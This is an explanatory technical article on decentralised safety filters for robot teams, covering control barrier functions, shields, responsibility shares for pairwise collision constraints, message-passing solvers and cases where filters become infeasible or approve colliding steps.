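# Decentralised safety filters: distributed shields and multi-robot control barrier functions

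## What is a safety filter, and what changes when each agent runs its own?

A safety filter is a component between a robot's controller and its motors. At each time step the controller proposes an action, called the *nominal action*. The filter passes the action if it is safe and otherwise changes it. The controller may be a hand-written program or a policy (a rule for choosing actions) learned through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. The filter needs a model of what is dangerous but no knowledge of the task, so engineers can give guarantees about a robot even when nobody can fully check its learned controller.

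Safety filters began with single machines. Keeping robots safe is harder in teams, such as drones in a swarm or vehicles in a warehouse, because the main danger to each robot is another robot choosing its own action at the same time.

A safety filter has to look more than one instant ahead, even for a single machine. *Human-AI Safety*, a 2024 paper that compares control engineering with AI safety, describes how an action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. For example, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. The two main families of filter, control barrier functions and shields, account for this in different ways.

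### Control barrier functions

Two robots are driving towards each other along a straight line. Their centres are 3 m apart and must stay at least 1 m apart. Each robot's controller proposes to drive forward at 0.8 m/s. We assume for now that the robots can change speed instantly.

The *safe set* contains every joint state that meets the requirement, here every pair of positions at least 1 m apart. A function h of the joint state describes this set. In this example, h is the distance minus 1 m, so it is positive inside the set, zero on the edge and negative outside. The filter has to make the set *forward invariant*, meaning that a system that starts in the set never leaves it.

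The crudest way to do this is to forbid h ever to fall, but then the robots could never approach each other at all. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, criticised earlier conditions of this type as too restrictive away from the edge of the set. They let h fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. In its simplest form their condition is

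dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant that the designer picks. If the condition holds throughout, h(t) is at least h(0)e^(−γt), which shrinks but never reaches zero. A function h is a *control barrier function* (CBF) if in every state some action within the robots' physical limits satisfies this *barrier condition*. More general versions replace γh with any continuous, strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero.

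Usually many actions satisfy the condition, and the filter takes the one closest to the nominal action. In the standard form, which *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) sets out compactly, the filter solves

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −γh(x).

Here x is the state, u is the action and u_nom is the nominal action. The function f(x) gives the motion without any action, and B(x) gives the effect of the action. The left side of the constraint is dh/dt, which is linear in u. Because the objective is quadratic in u, the problem is a *quadratic program* (QP), a type of optimisation that computers can solve quickly enough to repeat at every control step.

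With γ = 0.5 per second, the two robots have h = 2 m and may close the gap at no more than 1 m/s. Their proposed speeds add up to 1.6 m/s, so the filter sends the motors the closest permissible pair, 0.5 m/s each. If the robots were 5 m apart, the limit would be 2 m/s and both proposed speeds would pass unchanged. At 1.5 m apart, the limit would be 0.25 m/s.

Real robots have momentum, and distance alone then makes a poor h. Two robots 1.1 m apart at full speed are still inside the safe set, but they have no way to stop in time. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, dealt with this by building braking into the set. Their robots choose accelerations, and a pair counts as safe only while

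closing speed ≤ √(2(a₁ + a₂)(distance − D)),

where a₁ and a₂ are the strongest accelerations of the two robots and D is the minimum distance. If both drive at 0.8 m/s and can brake at 0.4 m/s², they need 1.6 m of free space beyond the minimum. The formula counts on both robots to brake.

### Shields

A *shield* uses a discrete model of the world, with a finite number of states, such as the cells of a grid. The designer writes the safety requirement in a formal language, often temporal logic, which can express order and duration. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre water tank that must not overflow or run dry, with a valve that must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Up to 2 litres per second can flow in. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because the tank might overflow before the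 valve is allowed to close.

The shield is the solution of a two-player *safety game*. One player is the agent. The other is the environment, which stands for everything outside the agent's control, such as wind or another robot. The agent loses if play ever reaches an unsafe state. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to solve the game backwards:

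1. Mark every unsafe state as dangerous.
2. Add each state in which the environment has some reply to every action of the agent that leads to a dangerous state.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to add.

The remaining states form the *winning region*, and the shield permits exactly those actions that keep the system inside it whatever the environment does.

Another robot can serve as the environment. Koenighofer and colleagues trained a simulated delivery drone in a grid world with a second drone, which they modelled as an adversary that tries to collide with it. The guarantee therefore held however the second drone behaved. The shielded drone never violated the safety requirement and learned the delivery task in a fraction of the time an unshielded one needed.

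A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe, much as the CBF program does. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) found in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* that pre-shielded agents performed better. Their post-shielded agents may have learned an unsafe strategy that the shield kept overriding. However, they applied the pre-shield during training and the post-shield only afterwards, so the comparison tests when the shield is introduced as much as how it intervenes.

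The choice between CBFs and shields depends mostly on the available model. CBFs work directly with continuous equations of motion, but someone has to find a valid h. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that no general method does this for every multi-agent system. An algorithm can compute a shield from the specification, but it needs a finite model, and the computation grows exponentially with the size of that model. Both guarantees depend on how accurately the model describes the real system.

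### Safety is not progress

Garg and colleagues use the customary definitions, in which a *safety* property means that something bad never happens and a *liveness* property means that something good eventually does. The CBF filter slows the two robots on the line as the gap between them shrinks, so they creep towards a distance of 1 m and never pass each other. They stay safe, but neither reaches its goal, which is called *deadlock*. Robots with room to turn aside can avoid this. In a two-robot test by Wang and colleagues, the filter stayed inactive until a collision was close, then guided the robots past each other to their goals. Wang and colleagues still saw robots with conflicting goals get stuck at times, and they left a remedy to future work.

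### Why safe training does not give safe execution

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls *centralised training with decentralised execution* (CTDE) the dominant approach to learning controllers for cooperating teams. During training, the algorithm may use information about the whole team, including the true state and every agent's actions. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations, sometimes with a little communication. A common version trains the agents with a *critic*, a network that estimates the value of the team's joint action and is discarded after training. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, Amato (2024) traces the idea back through planning research to work on team decisions in the 1950s. He knows of no formal definition of CTDE.

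Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) does not produce safety by itself. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) ran MADDPG, a well-known CTDE algorithm, without a shield and counted about 207 collisions in one test problem and 14,419 in another.

A filter can run during training, where the joint state is available anyway, and block every collision. A policy trained this way can still fail to learn to avoid collisions itself. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) tested this with soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm. Once they removed the filter, the policy collided in 98% of episodes.

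They give two reasons. The filter turns many different proposals into the same safe action, so an unsafe proposal earns the same reward as a safe one and the algorithm overvalues it. The filter also keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the training data contain few examples of how to escape one. The 98% comes from one algorithm in one set of simulations, and they do much better by training the policy to imitate the filter in artificial near-collision states. But the result fits a 2017 warning by Alshiekh and colleagues that penalising the learner for every unsafe proposal doesn't guarantee that the final policy will make none, so the post-shield has to stay on after training.

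Keeping the filter on after training is a problem for a team, because the filter used in training relied on information that no single robot has at run time. One solution is to give the robots their own filters. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026) drops the critic after training, but each group of robots keeps a safety filter and runs it without access to the global state.

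### The coupling problem

Whether one robot's action is safe can depend on what the others do at the same moment. Each robot can check from its own state that it will avoid a wall, but keeping a distance from another robot is a property of their joint state, so inspecting one robot's action is not enough to verify it.

The robots in the earlier example drive at 0.8 m/s and brake at 0.4 m/s², so each needs 0.8 m to stop. A filter that treats the other robot as a parked obstacle lets its own robot drive on until the centres are 1.8 m apart, which would leave just enough room to stop at the 1 m limit if the other robot really were parked. If both robots run such a filter, both brake at that point and together travel 1.6 m. Although neither filter made an error in its own calculation, the robots stop with their centres 0.2 m apart, provided their bodies are small enough not to collide first.

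The problem is clearer in a discrete setting, such as a grid where two robots stand on either side of an empty cell. Either robot can safely enter the cell if the other waits, but they collide if both move. Each filter could treat the other robot as an adversary, as Koenighofer and colleagues did with the second drone, but it would then block many moves that two cooperating robots could make safely.

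A central filter avoids the difficulty because it chooses all the actions together. Wang and colleagues start from one that solves a single QP for the whole team. It minimises the sum of squared changes to the robots' nominal actions, subject to one barrier condition for each pair and to each robot's acceleration limit. In the running example, it can let one robot move at 0.8 m/s if it slows the other to 0.2 m/s.

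A central filter needs a good deal of communication. At every step it must receive the state and proposed action of every robot and return the corrected actions before the situation has changed. *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (2025) points out that such joint computation needs more communication than exchanging states alone. According to Amato, central execution generally assumes fast, free and perfect communication. Robots on a shared radio channel can hardly count on that.

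Computation also grows with the number of robots. A team of n robots has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is one for two robots, 190 for twenty and 4,950 for a hundred. Gadipudi and colleagues measured 16.9 ms for the central QP with twenty agents, about a third of the time between two control steps. That is still fast enough, so communication is probably the stronger objection at this size. Discrete models become impractical with far fewer robots because the number of joint actions multiplies with each one added. If each robot can wait or move in four directions, two robots have 25 joint actions and ten have nearly ten million. According to Garg and colleagues, dividing up the shield allowed ElSayed-Aly and colleagues to go from two agents to four on a grid world. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says that central shielding already fails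 in practice with two.

### Decentralised and distributed filters

Each robot can instead compute its own correction, but the literature has no agreed names for the ways of doing this. Garg and colleagues call a system decentralised if its agents decide without communicating, and distributed if each agent decides for itself but also uses information that others send. They add that many authors use the two words interchangeably.

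A more useful distinction for safety filters is whether the robots negotiate their actions. With a *decentralised filter*, each robot chooses its own action without negotiation, although it may still receive its neighbours' positions and velocities. With a *distributed filter*, the robots exchange messages to solve one joint problem. This handles the coupling between their actions at run time, but it depends on messages arriving in time. The designer of a decentralised filter has to resolve the coupling beforehand, by dividing each pair's barrier condition into shares, or the shield into smaller shields, so that actions chosen separately are still safe in combination.

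## How do two robots divide one collision constraint between them?

A designer who divides a pair's barrier condition in advance needs two separate rules, one for each robot, that together imply the joint condition. The simplest case is a pair of robots whose filters set their velocities directly. Robots i and j are at positions p_i and p_j in a plane and move with velocities u_i and u_j. Their centres must stay at least D apart. A common barrier function for such a pair is

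h = |p_i − p_j|² − D².

The earlier example used the plain distance. Squaring it leaves the safe set unchanged and gives a simpler derivative:

dh/dt = 2(p_i − p_j)·(u_i − u_j).

The dot product picks out the part of the relative velocity that lies along the line between the robots. The barrier condition therefore limits how fast the robots close in on each other and leaves sideways motion free:

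2(p_i − p_j)·(u_i − u_j) ≥ −γh.

In *Distributed Safe Navigation of Multi-Agent Systems using Control Barrier Function-Based Controllers*, Mestres, Nieto-Granda and Cortés (2024) apply this condition to wheeled robots, which cannot slide sideways. They control a point slightly ahead of the wheel axle, because driving and turning together can move that point in any direction. They enlarge D to allow for the offset.

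### Splitting the condition in half

Each robot's velocity appears in its own term, so the condition splits into two lines:

2(p_i − p_j)·u_i ≥ −γh/2 for robot i,

2(p_j − p_i)·u_j ≥ −γh/2 for robot j.

The two halves add up to the joint condition, so if both robots satisfy their halves at every instant, the joint condition holds too, and h stays positive if it starts positive. To check its half, robot i needs D, γ and both robots' positions, but not its neighbour's velocity. Real filters recompute only at intervals, however, so robots that each satisfy their half at the start of a control step can still get too close before the next one.

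Suppose the centres are 2 m apart, D is 1 m and γ is 1 per second. Then h = 4 − 1 = 3. If the robots close in at speed c, the left side of the joint condition is −4c, so c can be at most 0.75 m/s. The split limits each robot's approach speed to 0.375 m/s. At 1.2 m apart, the joint limit is about 0.18 m/s and each robot gets about 0.09 m/s.

The shares don't have to be equal. Robot i can take a fraction α of the right-hand side and robot j the remaining 1 − α, and the two conditions still add up to the joint condition. Each robot's fraction is its *responsibility share*. With α = 0.8, robot i may approach at 0.6 m/s and robot j at 0.15 m/s. A designer can fix the shares by rule, compute them from what the robots can do, or learn them from observed behaviour.

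### The price of not exchanging actions

Now suppose robot j backs away at 1 m/s. The joint condition would let robot i follow at 1.75 m/s, because the gap would close at only 0.75 m/s. The split still limits robot i to 0.375 m/s, even if it detects that robot j is retreating. Robot j's half of the constraint allows it to turn round at any moment and approach at 0.375 m/s, and robot i's limit has to be safe in that case too.

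The equal split can force robots in a convoy to keep a larger gap than a central filter would require. Two robots driving one behind the other at 1 m/s are not getting closer, so a central filter would let them keep a gap of 2 m. Under the equal split, the rear robot has to drop back until its own speed limit reaches 1 m/s, at a distance of about 4.2 m.

The equal split can also slow the robots more than necessary when both are approaching. Suppose the controllers propose 0.8 m/s for robot i and 0.2 m/s for robot j, which is 0.25 m/s too much in total. The central program subtracts 0.125 m/s from each, giving 0.675 and 0.075 m/s. The equal split cuts robot i to 0.375 m/s and leaves robot j at 0.2 m/s, which makes the sum of squared changes nearly six times as large as in the central solution. A share of α = 0.9 would have given the central solution, but the best share depends on both proposals,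 and neither robot has access to the other's. Tan and Dimarogonas (2022) make the general point in *Distributed implementation of control barrier functions for multi-agent systems* that fixed shares give a safe action but usually not the one closest to what the controllers proposed.

An equal split relies on the neighbour doing its part, and other assumptions about the neighbour give very different speed limits. Garg and colleagues describe filters in which a robot assumes that the others keep their current velocity, actively avoid it or actively chase it. If robot i assumes that its retreating neighbour will keep going, it may follow at 1.75 m/s, which is safe until the neighbour stops. If it assumes that the neighbour is chasing it at up to 1 m/s, it has to back away at 0.25 m/s whenever the two are 2 m apart, whatever the neighbour is doing.

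A robot can also try to reconstruct the central solution on its own. *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers* compares several policies for robots that do not communicate. In the most complex policy, each robot keeps its own copy of everyone's actions and adjusts it based on what it observes. The robots' copies may disagree.

### Safety barrier certificates for robots that need room to brake

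*Safety barrier certificates* are pairwise conditions for robots with momentum, so their barrier function has to allow for braking. Borrmann, Wang, Ames and Egerstedt published the first version in 2015, in which the two robots in a pair share the work of avoidance equally. Wang and colleagues extended it in 2016 to teams whose robots accelerate and brake differently.

They start from the braking rule given earlier, in which a_i and a_j are the strongest accelerations of the two robots. The barrier function is the amount by which the pair is below its speed limit:

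h = v_max − v, where v_max = √(2(a_i + a_j)(distance − D))

and v is the closing speed. At v_max the pair can just stop in time if both robots brake as hard as they can. Wang and colleagues let h fall at a rate of up to γh³ instead of γh. For two robots heading straight at each other and braking at b_i and b_j, the condition then works out as

b_i + b_j ≥ (a_i + a_j)·v/v_max − γh³.

While the robots are far apart or slow, the right side is negative and neither has to brake. At the edge of the safe set, v equals v_max and h is zero, so the braking on the left must add up to a_i + a_j. Both robots then have to brake at full strength, which leaves no choice in how to divide the braking.

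Equal shares fail for robots with unequal acceleration limits. Wang and colleagues ran a trial with small Khepera robots, which can accelerate at 2.0 m/s², and a large Magellan, which can accelerate at 0.5 m/s². At the edge of the safe set, a Khepera and the Magellan together need 2.5 m/s² of braking. Equal shares would require 1.25 m/s² from each, more than twice the Magellan's limit. Shares in proportion to the acceleration limits, a_i/(a_i + a_j) and a_j/(a_i + a_j), assign 80% to the Khepera and 20% to the Magellan, so each brakes at its own limit.

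Even proportional shares can require too much of a weak robot, depending on which quantity the robots divide. Wang and colleagues give three versions, all of which add up to the joint condition. In one, each robot must compensate for the effect of its own motion on h and gets a proportional share of the permitted fall γh³. Under this rule, if the Magellan drives towards a parked Khepera and reaches the edge of the safe set, it must brake at 2.5 m/s², five times its limit, while the Khepera has to do nothing. Wang and colleagues adopted the version that divides the required braking in proportion to the robots' limits, so in a head-on approach neither has to brake harder than it can. A robot with several neighbours can still face conflicting requirements.

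In one simulation, six robots had to swap places across a circle. The small robots, which could accelerate at up to 1.2 m/s², did most of the avoiding. The one large robot, limited to 0.6 m/s², slowed down but kept to its course. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a shared laboratory where remote users run their own programs on a swarm of small robots. The laboratory uses safety barrier certificates to change users' commands only when a collision is imminent.

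A robot needs to know how hard its neighbour can brake to compute a proportional share, but it may not have that information. Wang and colleagues list the version they adopt as needing no parameters from the neighbour, although its formula still contains the neighbour's acceleration limit. They prove that an estimate of this limit is enough, as long as it is never too high. A robot that underestimates its neighbour takes a larger share itself. If the Khepera and the Magellan each start by assuming that the other can manage only 0.5 m/s², their shares are 0.8 and 0.5. These add up to 1.3, so the pair brakes earlier than necessary.

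Each robot then watches its neighbour and raises the estimate whenever it sees a stronger acceleration, but never lowers it. This is safe if the measurements are accurate, but a noisy reading above the true limit would leave the robot relying on braking that its neighbour cannot deliver. The other robots also never become less cautious around a neighbour that always drives gently.

The robots do not have to agree on γ either. A robot with a larger γ lets h fall faster, so it can approach the other robot faster. Wang and colleagues prove that a pair with different values stays safe and behaves as if both used an average weighted by their acceleration limits. The velocity example is similar. With γ = 2 for robot i and γ = 1 for robot j, the limits are 0.75 and 0.375 m/s, and their sum is the joint limit for γ = 1.5. In simulation, the robot with the smaller γ went round the other, which drove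 straight to its goal. A designer can therefore give some robots priority without any messages between them.

### Shares for robots that steer differently

An acceleration limit describes a robot well if the robot can accelerate equally in every direction. It describes a car-like robot much less well, because such a robot may have strong brakes but cannot move sideways. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes each robot's share of the constraint from what the robot can do at that moment in the direction relevant to avoiding the collision. The paper's robot teams mix five types: one that can accelerate in any direction, two that can turn on the spot, one that steers like a car, and one that steers like a car but cannot reverse.

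They keep the squared-distance function h but also constrain its rate of change, because their robots, too, control acceleration. The combination ψ = dh/dt + λ₁h must stay nonnegative, which forces the robots to slow their approach as h shrinks. A second barrier condition, dψ/dt ≥ −λ₂ψ, keeps ψ nonnegative. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ have the same role as γ. The second condition contains one term for each robot's acceleration and a remainder that depends only on their current positions and velocities. When the remainder is negative, the two acceleration terms must together at least offset it, so the robots must accelerate away from each other, and the shares determine how much each contributes. A robot with a larger share must therefore contribute more acceleration in this case, whereas in the velocity example a larger share gave it more freedom.

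The calculation first divides the constraint in proportion to how strongly each robot can accelerate towards the velocity that its controller proposes, so a robot that can get back on course more easily receives a larger share. It then checks whether the robots can deliver their shares and adjusts them if not. Suppose the pair needs 10 units of separating acceleration, and robot i can supply at most 3 and robot j at most 9. Robot i's share must then lie between 0.1 and 0.3, so the second step would reduce a share of 0.4 to 0.3. An equal split would require 5 units from robot i and leave its filter with no admissible action.

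If robot j could supply only 5 units, the two robots could not satisfy the constraint however they divided it. In that case, Kim and colleagues set both shares to one half, and a robot whose program has no solution brakes as hard as it can.

Both robots must reach the same division, so each needs to know the other's limits and the velocity the other's controller proposes. Position sensors cannot measure that proposed velocity, so although the robots do not negotiate under this scheme, in practice they probably still have to exchange messages.

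Kim and colleagues simulated teams of 10, 20 and 30 robots driving between random points in a square with 11 m sides, with 50 trials for each team size. The nominal controller already steered robots away from each other, but without any guarantee. They counted it as a violation when two robots came closer than the safety distance, which includes a margin around each body, so not every violation is a collision.

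| Method | Arrivals, 10 robots | Arrivals, 30 robots | Violations per trial, 10 robots | Violations per trial, 30 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability-aware shares | 97.4% | 89.6% | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| Nominal controller without a filter | 94.2% | 87.1% | 4.3 | 59.7 |
| Filter that models every robot as able to accelerate in any direction | 42.4% | 29.9% | 2.5 | 25.2 |
| Filter that treats neighbours as worst-case obstacles | 33.4% | 1.0% | 0.0 | 1.4 |

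The robots in the last row assumed the worst about every neighbour. They rarely came too close to one another, but in the larger teams hardly any reached their goals. Compared with the unfiltered controller, the capability-aware filter cut violations by more than 90%, and slightly more robots reached their goals. Some violations remained because the safety proof assumes that every robot's program always has a solution, and this assumption failed in a crowd of 30.

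A separate test isolated the effect of the shares by changing only the rule for dividing the work, whereas the rows of the table also differ in other ways. With 30 robots and equal shares, a robot's program had no solution in 3.48% of control steps. Capability-based shares reduced this to 2.29%, and adding the check on what each robot can deliver reduced it to 1.92%.

Nearly all the gain came from the robots that steer like cars. For those that could not reverse, the rate at which the programs had no solution fell from 13.47% to 6.62%. The rate hardly changed for the three more manoeuvrable types, which suggests that equal shares are good enough for a team of similar, agile robots. The test did not measure how many violations the better shares prevented.

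### Solving the joint program by exchanging messages

All of these rules set the shares without computing the best compromise between the two proposals. Robots that can communicate can adjust the shares as they go. Tan and Dimarogonas showed how to do this so that the robots end up with the actions a central filter would choose, without a central computer.

Their method gives each robot an extra number, y, which it updates and sends to its neighbours. In the velocity example, with y measured in suitable units, the two approach limits become

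0.375 − (y_i − y_j) m/s for robot i,

0.375 − (y_j − y_i) m/s for robot j.

The difference between the two numbers raises one robot's limit and lowers the other's by the same amount, so the two limits always add up to 0.75 m/s.

The robots then compare how far each proposal is above its limit. The limit of the robot with the larger excess rises, and the other robot's limit falls by the same amount. With proposals of 0.8 and 0.2 m/s, robot i starts 0.425 m/s above its limit and robot j starts 0.175 m/s below. The limits shift to 0.675 and 0.075 m/s, where both proposals are 0.125 m/s above them. These limits are exactly the central solution.

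The method also lets a robot approach faster when its neighbour retreats, which the fixed split did not. Suppose robot i's controller proposes 1.5 m/s towards robot j while robot j backs away at 1 m/s. The limits shift to 1.625 m/s for robot i and −0.875 m/s for robot j, so both proposals pass unchanged. The negative limit requires robot j to keep retreating at 0.875 m/s or more. Robot i can rely on this retreat because robot j's own filter enforces it.

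### Is the pair safe before the numbers settle?

A robot cannot wait for a long calculation to finish before it moves. Many distributed optimisation algorithms satisfy the joint constraint only once they have converged, and Tan and Dimarogonas warn that the robots could leave the safe set before then. *Distributed safe control design and probabilistic safety verification for multi-agent systems* presents a different iterative algorithm that, when run in full, gives an optimal action satisfying all the barrier conditions. The paper also offers a version that stops early to make computation practical, and a separate procedure for assessing how safe that version is.

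The method of Tan and Dimarogonas avoids the problem because the extra terms cancel for any value of y. A bad value can make one robot needlessly slow, but the sum of the two limits stays the same. Safety therefore holds from the start, provided each robot's own program has a solution. Convergence affects only how close the actions are to the central solution. They reach it in finite time if the situation changes slowly enough relative to how fast the robots update y.

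The first version handled only one constraint for the whole team, whereas collision avoidance needs one for each pair of robots, and it assumed that the robots' actions had no upper limit. In *Distributed barrier function-enabled human-in-the-loop control for multi-robot systems*, Fernandez-Ayala, Tan and Dimarogonas (2023) addressed the single-constraint restriction by merging several constraints into one through a smooth approximation of their minimum. They also identified situations in which the merged version could fail and proposed a fix.

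*A continuous-time violation-free multi-agent optimization algorithm* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the constraints separate and gives each robot one extra number per constraint. In every round, a robot sends its neighbours these numbers and one *multiplier* per constraint, which measures how strongly that constraint restricts it. With one constraint for each of the 190 pairs in a team of twenty, that is 380 numbers. Another version needs fewer numbers because most constraints involve only a few robots.

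Mestres and colleagues use the same kind of cancellation for several constraints and run the calculation while the robots are driving. Each robot exchanges its state, its extra numbers and its multipliers with its neighbours, then solves its own small program. They prove that the robots stay safe however slowly the calculation runs compared with the motion. The actions stay near the central solution only if the calculation is fast enough and starts close to the right values, so they compute starting values before the robots set off.

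Using this method, simulated teams of three and five robots driving in formation and a team of three physical robots all completed their routes without collisions. The tests were easier than driving through a dense crowd, since each robot only had to avoid the two robots that were nearest to it at the start.

All these proofs assume that each robot's own program has a solution. Mestres and colleagues assume this for every possible value of the extra numbers. A robot with a top speed cannot satisfy that assumption, because a large enough value would require it to retreat faster than it can drive. Mestres and colleagues observe that a solution often exists when the numbers are close to their best values, which helps in normal operation but is not a guarantee. Tan and colleagues show that a solution exists if a robot's constraints all act in independent directions. A robot that moves in a plane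 has only two independent directions, so three close neighbours already violate this condition, although a solution may still exist.

The cancellation also depends on both robots using the same numbers at the same time. Suppose the limits in the example have settled at 0.675 m/s for robot i and 0.075 m/s for robot j, and robot j's controller then proposes a higher speed. The limits should move back towards 0.375 m/s each. If robot j raises its limit to 0.375 m/s but the message to robot i is lost, robot i can still drive at up to 0.675 m/s, and the two limits add up to 1.05 m/s instead of the safe 0.75. Tan and colleagues therefore specify that digital robots exchange their numbers synchronously. Fixed shares do not have this weakness because they never change.

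Links between moving robots also appear and disappear as the robots drive in and out of range. Cheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distributed Safety-Critical Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Communication Topologies* that most earlier distributed methods assume a fixed network. When a link appears or disappears, the extra numbers can jump, and the number of them a robot must handle changes. Cheng and colleagues phase each link in and out smoothly as the distance changes. They prove that the robots avoid collisions, stay connected and reach their target region, and they have tested the method in simulation.

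## When does a robot's filter have no safe action left, or approve a collision?

Proofs about shared barrier conditions usually assume that every robot's program has a solution at every step. When no admissible action satisfies all the conditions, the program is *infeasible* and the guarantee no longer holds. This can happen because a robot's brakes are too weak or because its neighbours impose conflicting constraints on it. A filter that acts at intervals can also fail even when every program has a solution, by approving two steps that together cause a collision.

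### Too little room to brake

A robot drives down a corridor towards a wall at 2 m/s and can brake at no more than 1 m/s², so it needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 m to stop. If only 1.5 m remain, it will hit the wall whatever its filter does. But it still counts as safe if the safe set contains every position short of the wall.

The filter can let the robot reach this point without ever breaking the barrier condition. Suppose h is the distance to the wall and γ is 2 per second. The condition then limits the speed to 2h, so the robot may keep driving at 2 m/s until it is 1 m from the wall, although it should have started braking at 2 m. From there the speed limit falls at γ times the robot's speed, so the condition requires braking at 2 × 2 = 4 m/s², four times what the robot can do.

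Lowering γ to 0.5 helps because the robot then starts to slow 4 m from the wall and never has to brake harder than 1 m/s², but 4 m is twice the distance it needs. Wang and colleagues reduced this kind of waste by building the stopping distance into h, which is easy for robots that accelerate equally in every direction and harder for cars in narrow lanes. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) write in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that no general method finds a valid barrier function once acceleration and steering have limits. Engineers therefore often use functions that nobody has shown to be valid. Filters built on these functions lack *recursive feasibility*, the guarantee that a filter that finds a safe action now will also find one at every later step.

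### Neighbours on both sides

Suppose robot B stands still in the corridor while robot A approaches from the left and robot C from the right. Each can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s². A and B need 1 m/s² of separating acceleration between them, as do B and C, and the designer has split this equally within each pair. A and C must therefore each brake at 0.5 m/s². B must accelerate at 0.5 m/s² to the right to get away from A, and at 0.5 m/s² to the left to get away from C. B cannot do both. A central filter would make A and C brake at 1 m/s² and leave B where it is.

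If A and C approach faster, a central filter can't help either. Suppose each pair needs 2 m/s². B could escape from A if C were not there, and from C if A were not there, so a filter that considers each pair separately finds each one safe, but the three robots together have no safe action left.

Autenrieb and Spiller (2025), in *Decentralized CBF-based Safety Filters for Collision Avoidance of Cooperative Missile Systems*, discuss such conflicts as the *leaky corner* problem, which they take from Aloor, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*. They define it as pairwise safe sets intersecting so that no admissible action satisfies all the constraints. The system may still be physically able to keep its distances, they add, as in the slower version of the corridor example. They describe finding these states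 without a full reachability analysis as an open question. That analysis computes every state from which a collision is unavoidable, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

Autenrieb and Spiller let their filter break the less urgent constraints. Each pair's constraint gets a *slack variable*, the amount by which the action may violate it, and a penalty for using that slack. The penalty is high for a neighbour that is close or will soon be at its closest, and low for a distant one. The program then always has a solution, but the guarantee no longer covers the pairs whose constraints it relaxes.

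Their simulation hardly tests this scheme. It has three interceptor missiles, two of which collide after 6.43 seconds without the filter and reach their targets with it. The third stays well clear, so no missile faces two conflicting demands. The simulation is also not covered by the proof for a single pair, which requires a safety distance greater than the top speed squared, divided by the maximum acceleration. For these missiles that threshold is about 239 m, and the two that collide start 200 m apart.

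Aloor and colleagues use reachability analysis to make a conservative estimate of the region where constraints cannot conflict, and train the policy to spend as little time as possible outside it. A safety filter still checks every action. The training makes conflicts rarer but does not rule them out.

### Two approved steps that end in a collision

The halves of a barrier condition add up exactly in continuous time, but not always over the finite steps that a digital filter approves.

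Two robots stand with their centres 2.0 m apart and must stay at least 1.9 m apart, so h = 2.0² − 1.9² = 0.39. Suppose the filters let the pair use up all of h in one step, with each robot allowed half. Each robot checks its own step against the other's position before the step, and must leave h at 0.195 or more.

Each robot proposes to move 0.2 m towards the other and 0.76 m north. The distance from each robot's new position to its neighbour's old position is √(1.8² + 0.76²), about 1.95 m. This gives h = 0.208, so both filters approve. But both robots move north by the same amount, so they end up only 1.6 m apart, with h = −1.05.

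To see where the error comes from, let d be the vector from robot j to robot i, D the minimum distance, and s_i and s_j the two steps. Multiplying out the new squared distance gives

new h = |d + s_i − s_j|² − D²

= h + (2d·s_i + |s_i|²) + (−2d·s_j + |s_j|²) − 2s_i·s_j.

The first bracket is the change in h that robot i calculates assuming robot j stays still. The second is the change that robot j calculates assuming robot i stays still. The last part, −2s_i·s_j, is the *mixed term*, which neither robot's check includes. In the example, each bracket is about −0.18, which looks harmless, but the mixed term is about −1.08.

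The mixed term is negative when the robots move in broadly the same direction and positive when they drive straight at each other. It shrinks with the square of the step length, so it vanishes in continuous time. The formula is more complicated for rectangular vehicles, because the direction that best separates two rectangles changes with their headings. Xu and colleagues point out that this formula also has a mixed term, which can be negative.

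The robots can avoid the error by measuring both steps along the line through their old positions and ignoring sideways motion. They have 0.1 m to spare along that line, so each may move 0.05 m towards the other, and both 0.2 m steps fail the check. If each robot stays within its 0.05 m limit, their distance along the line is at least 1.9 m, and their true distance cannot be shorter than that.

### Checking the braking manoeuvre to its end

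A filter can avoid infeasibility by looking further ahead. Before approving an action, it predicts what would happen if every robot took its next step and then followed a fixed *backup manoeuvre*, such as braking to a standstill. It approves the action only if no robots collide before they have all stopped. The robots then have at least one safe action at the next step, because they can carry out the manoeuvre the filter has just checked. The same argument applies at every later step, so a safe action always remains, a property called recursive feasibility.

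This also settles conflicts between neighbours, because a single manoeuvre has passed the checks for every pair at once. In the corridor, A and C would have had to slow down while they could still stop without help from B.

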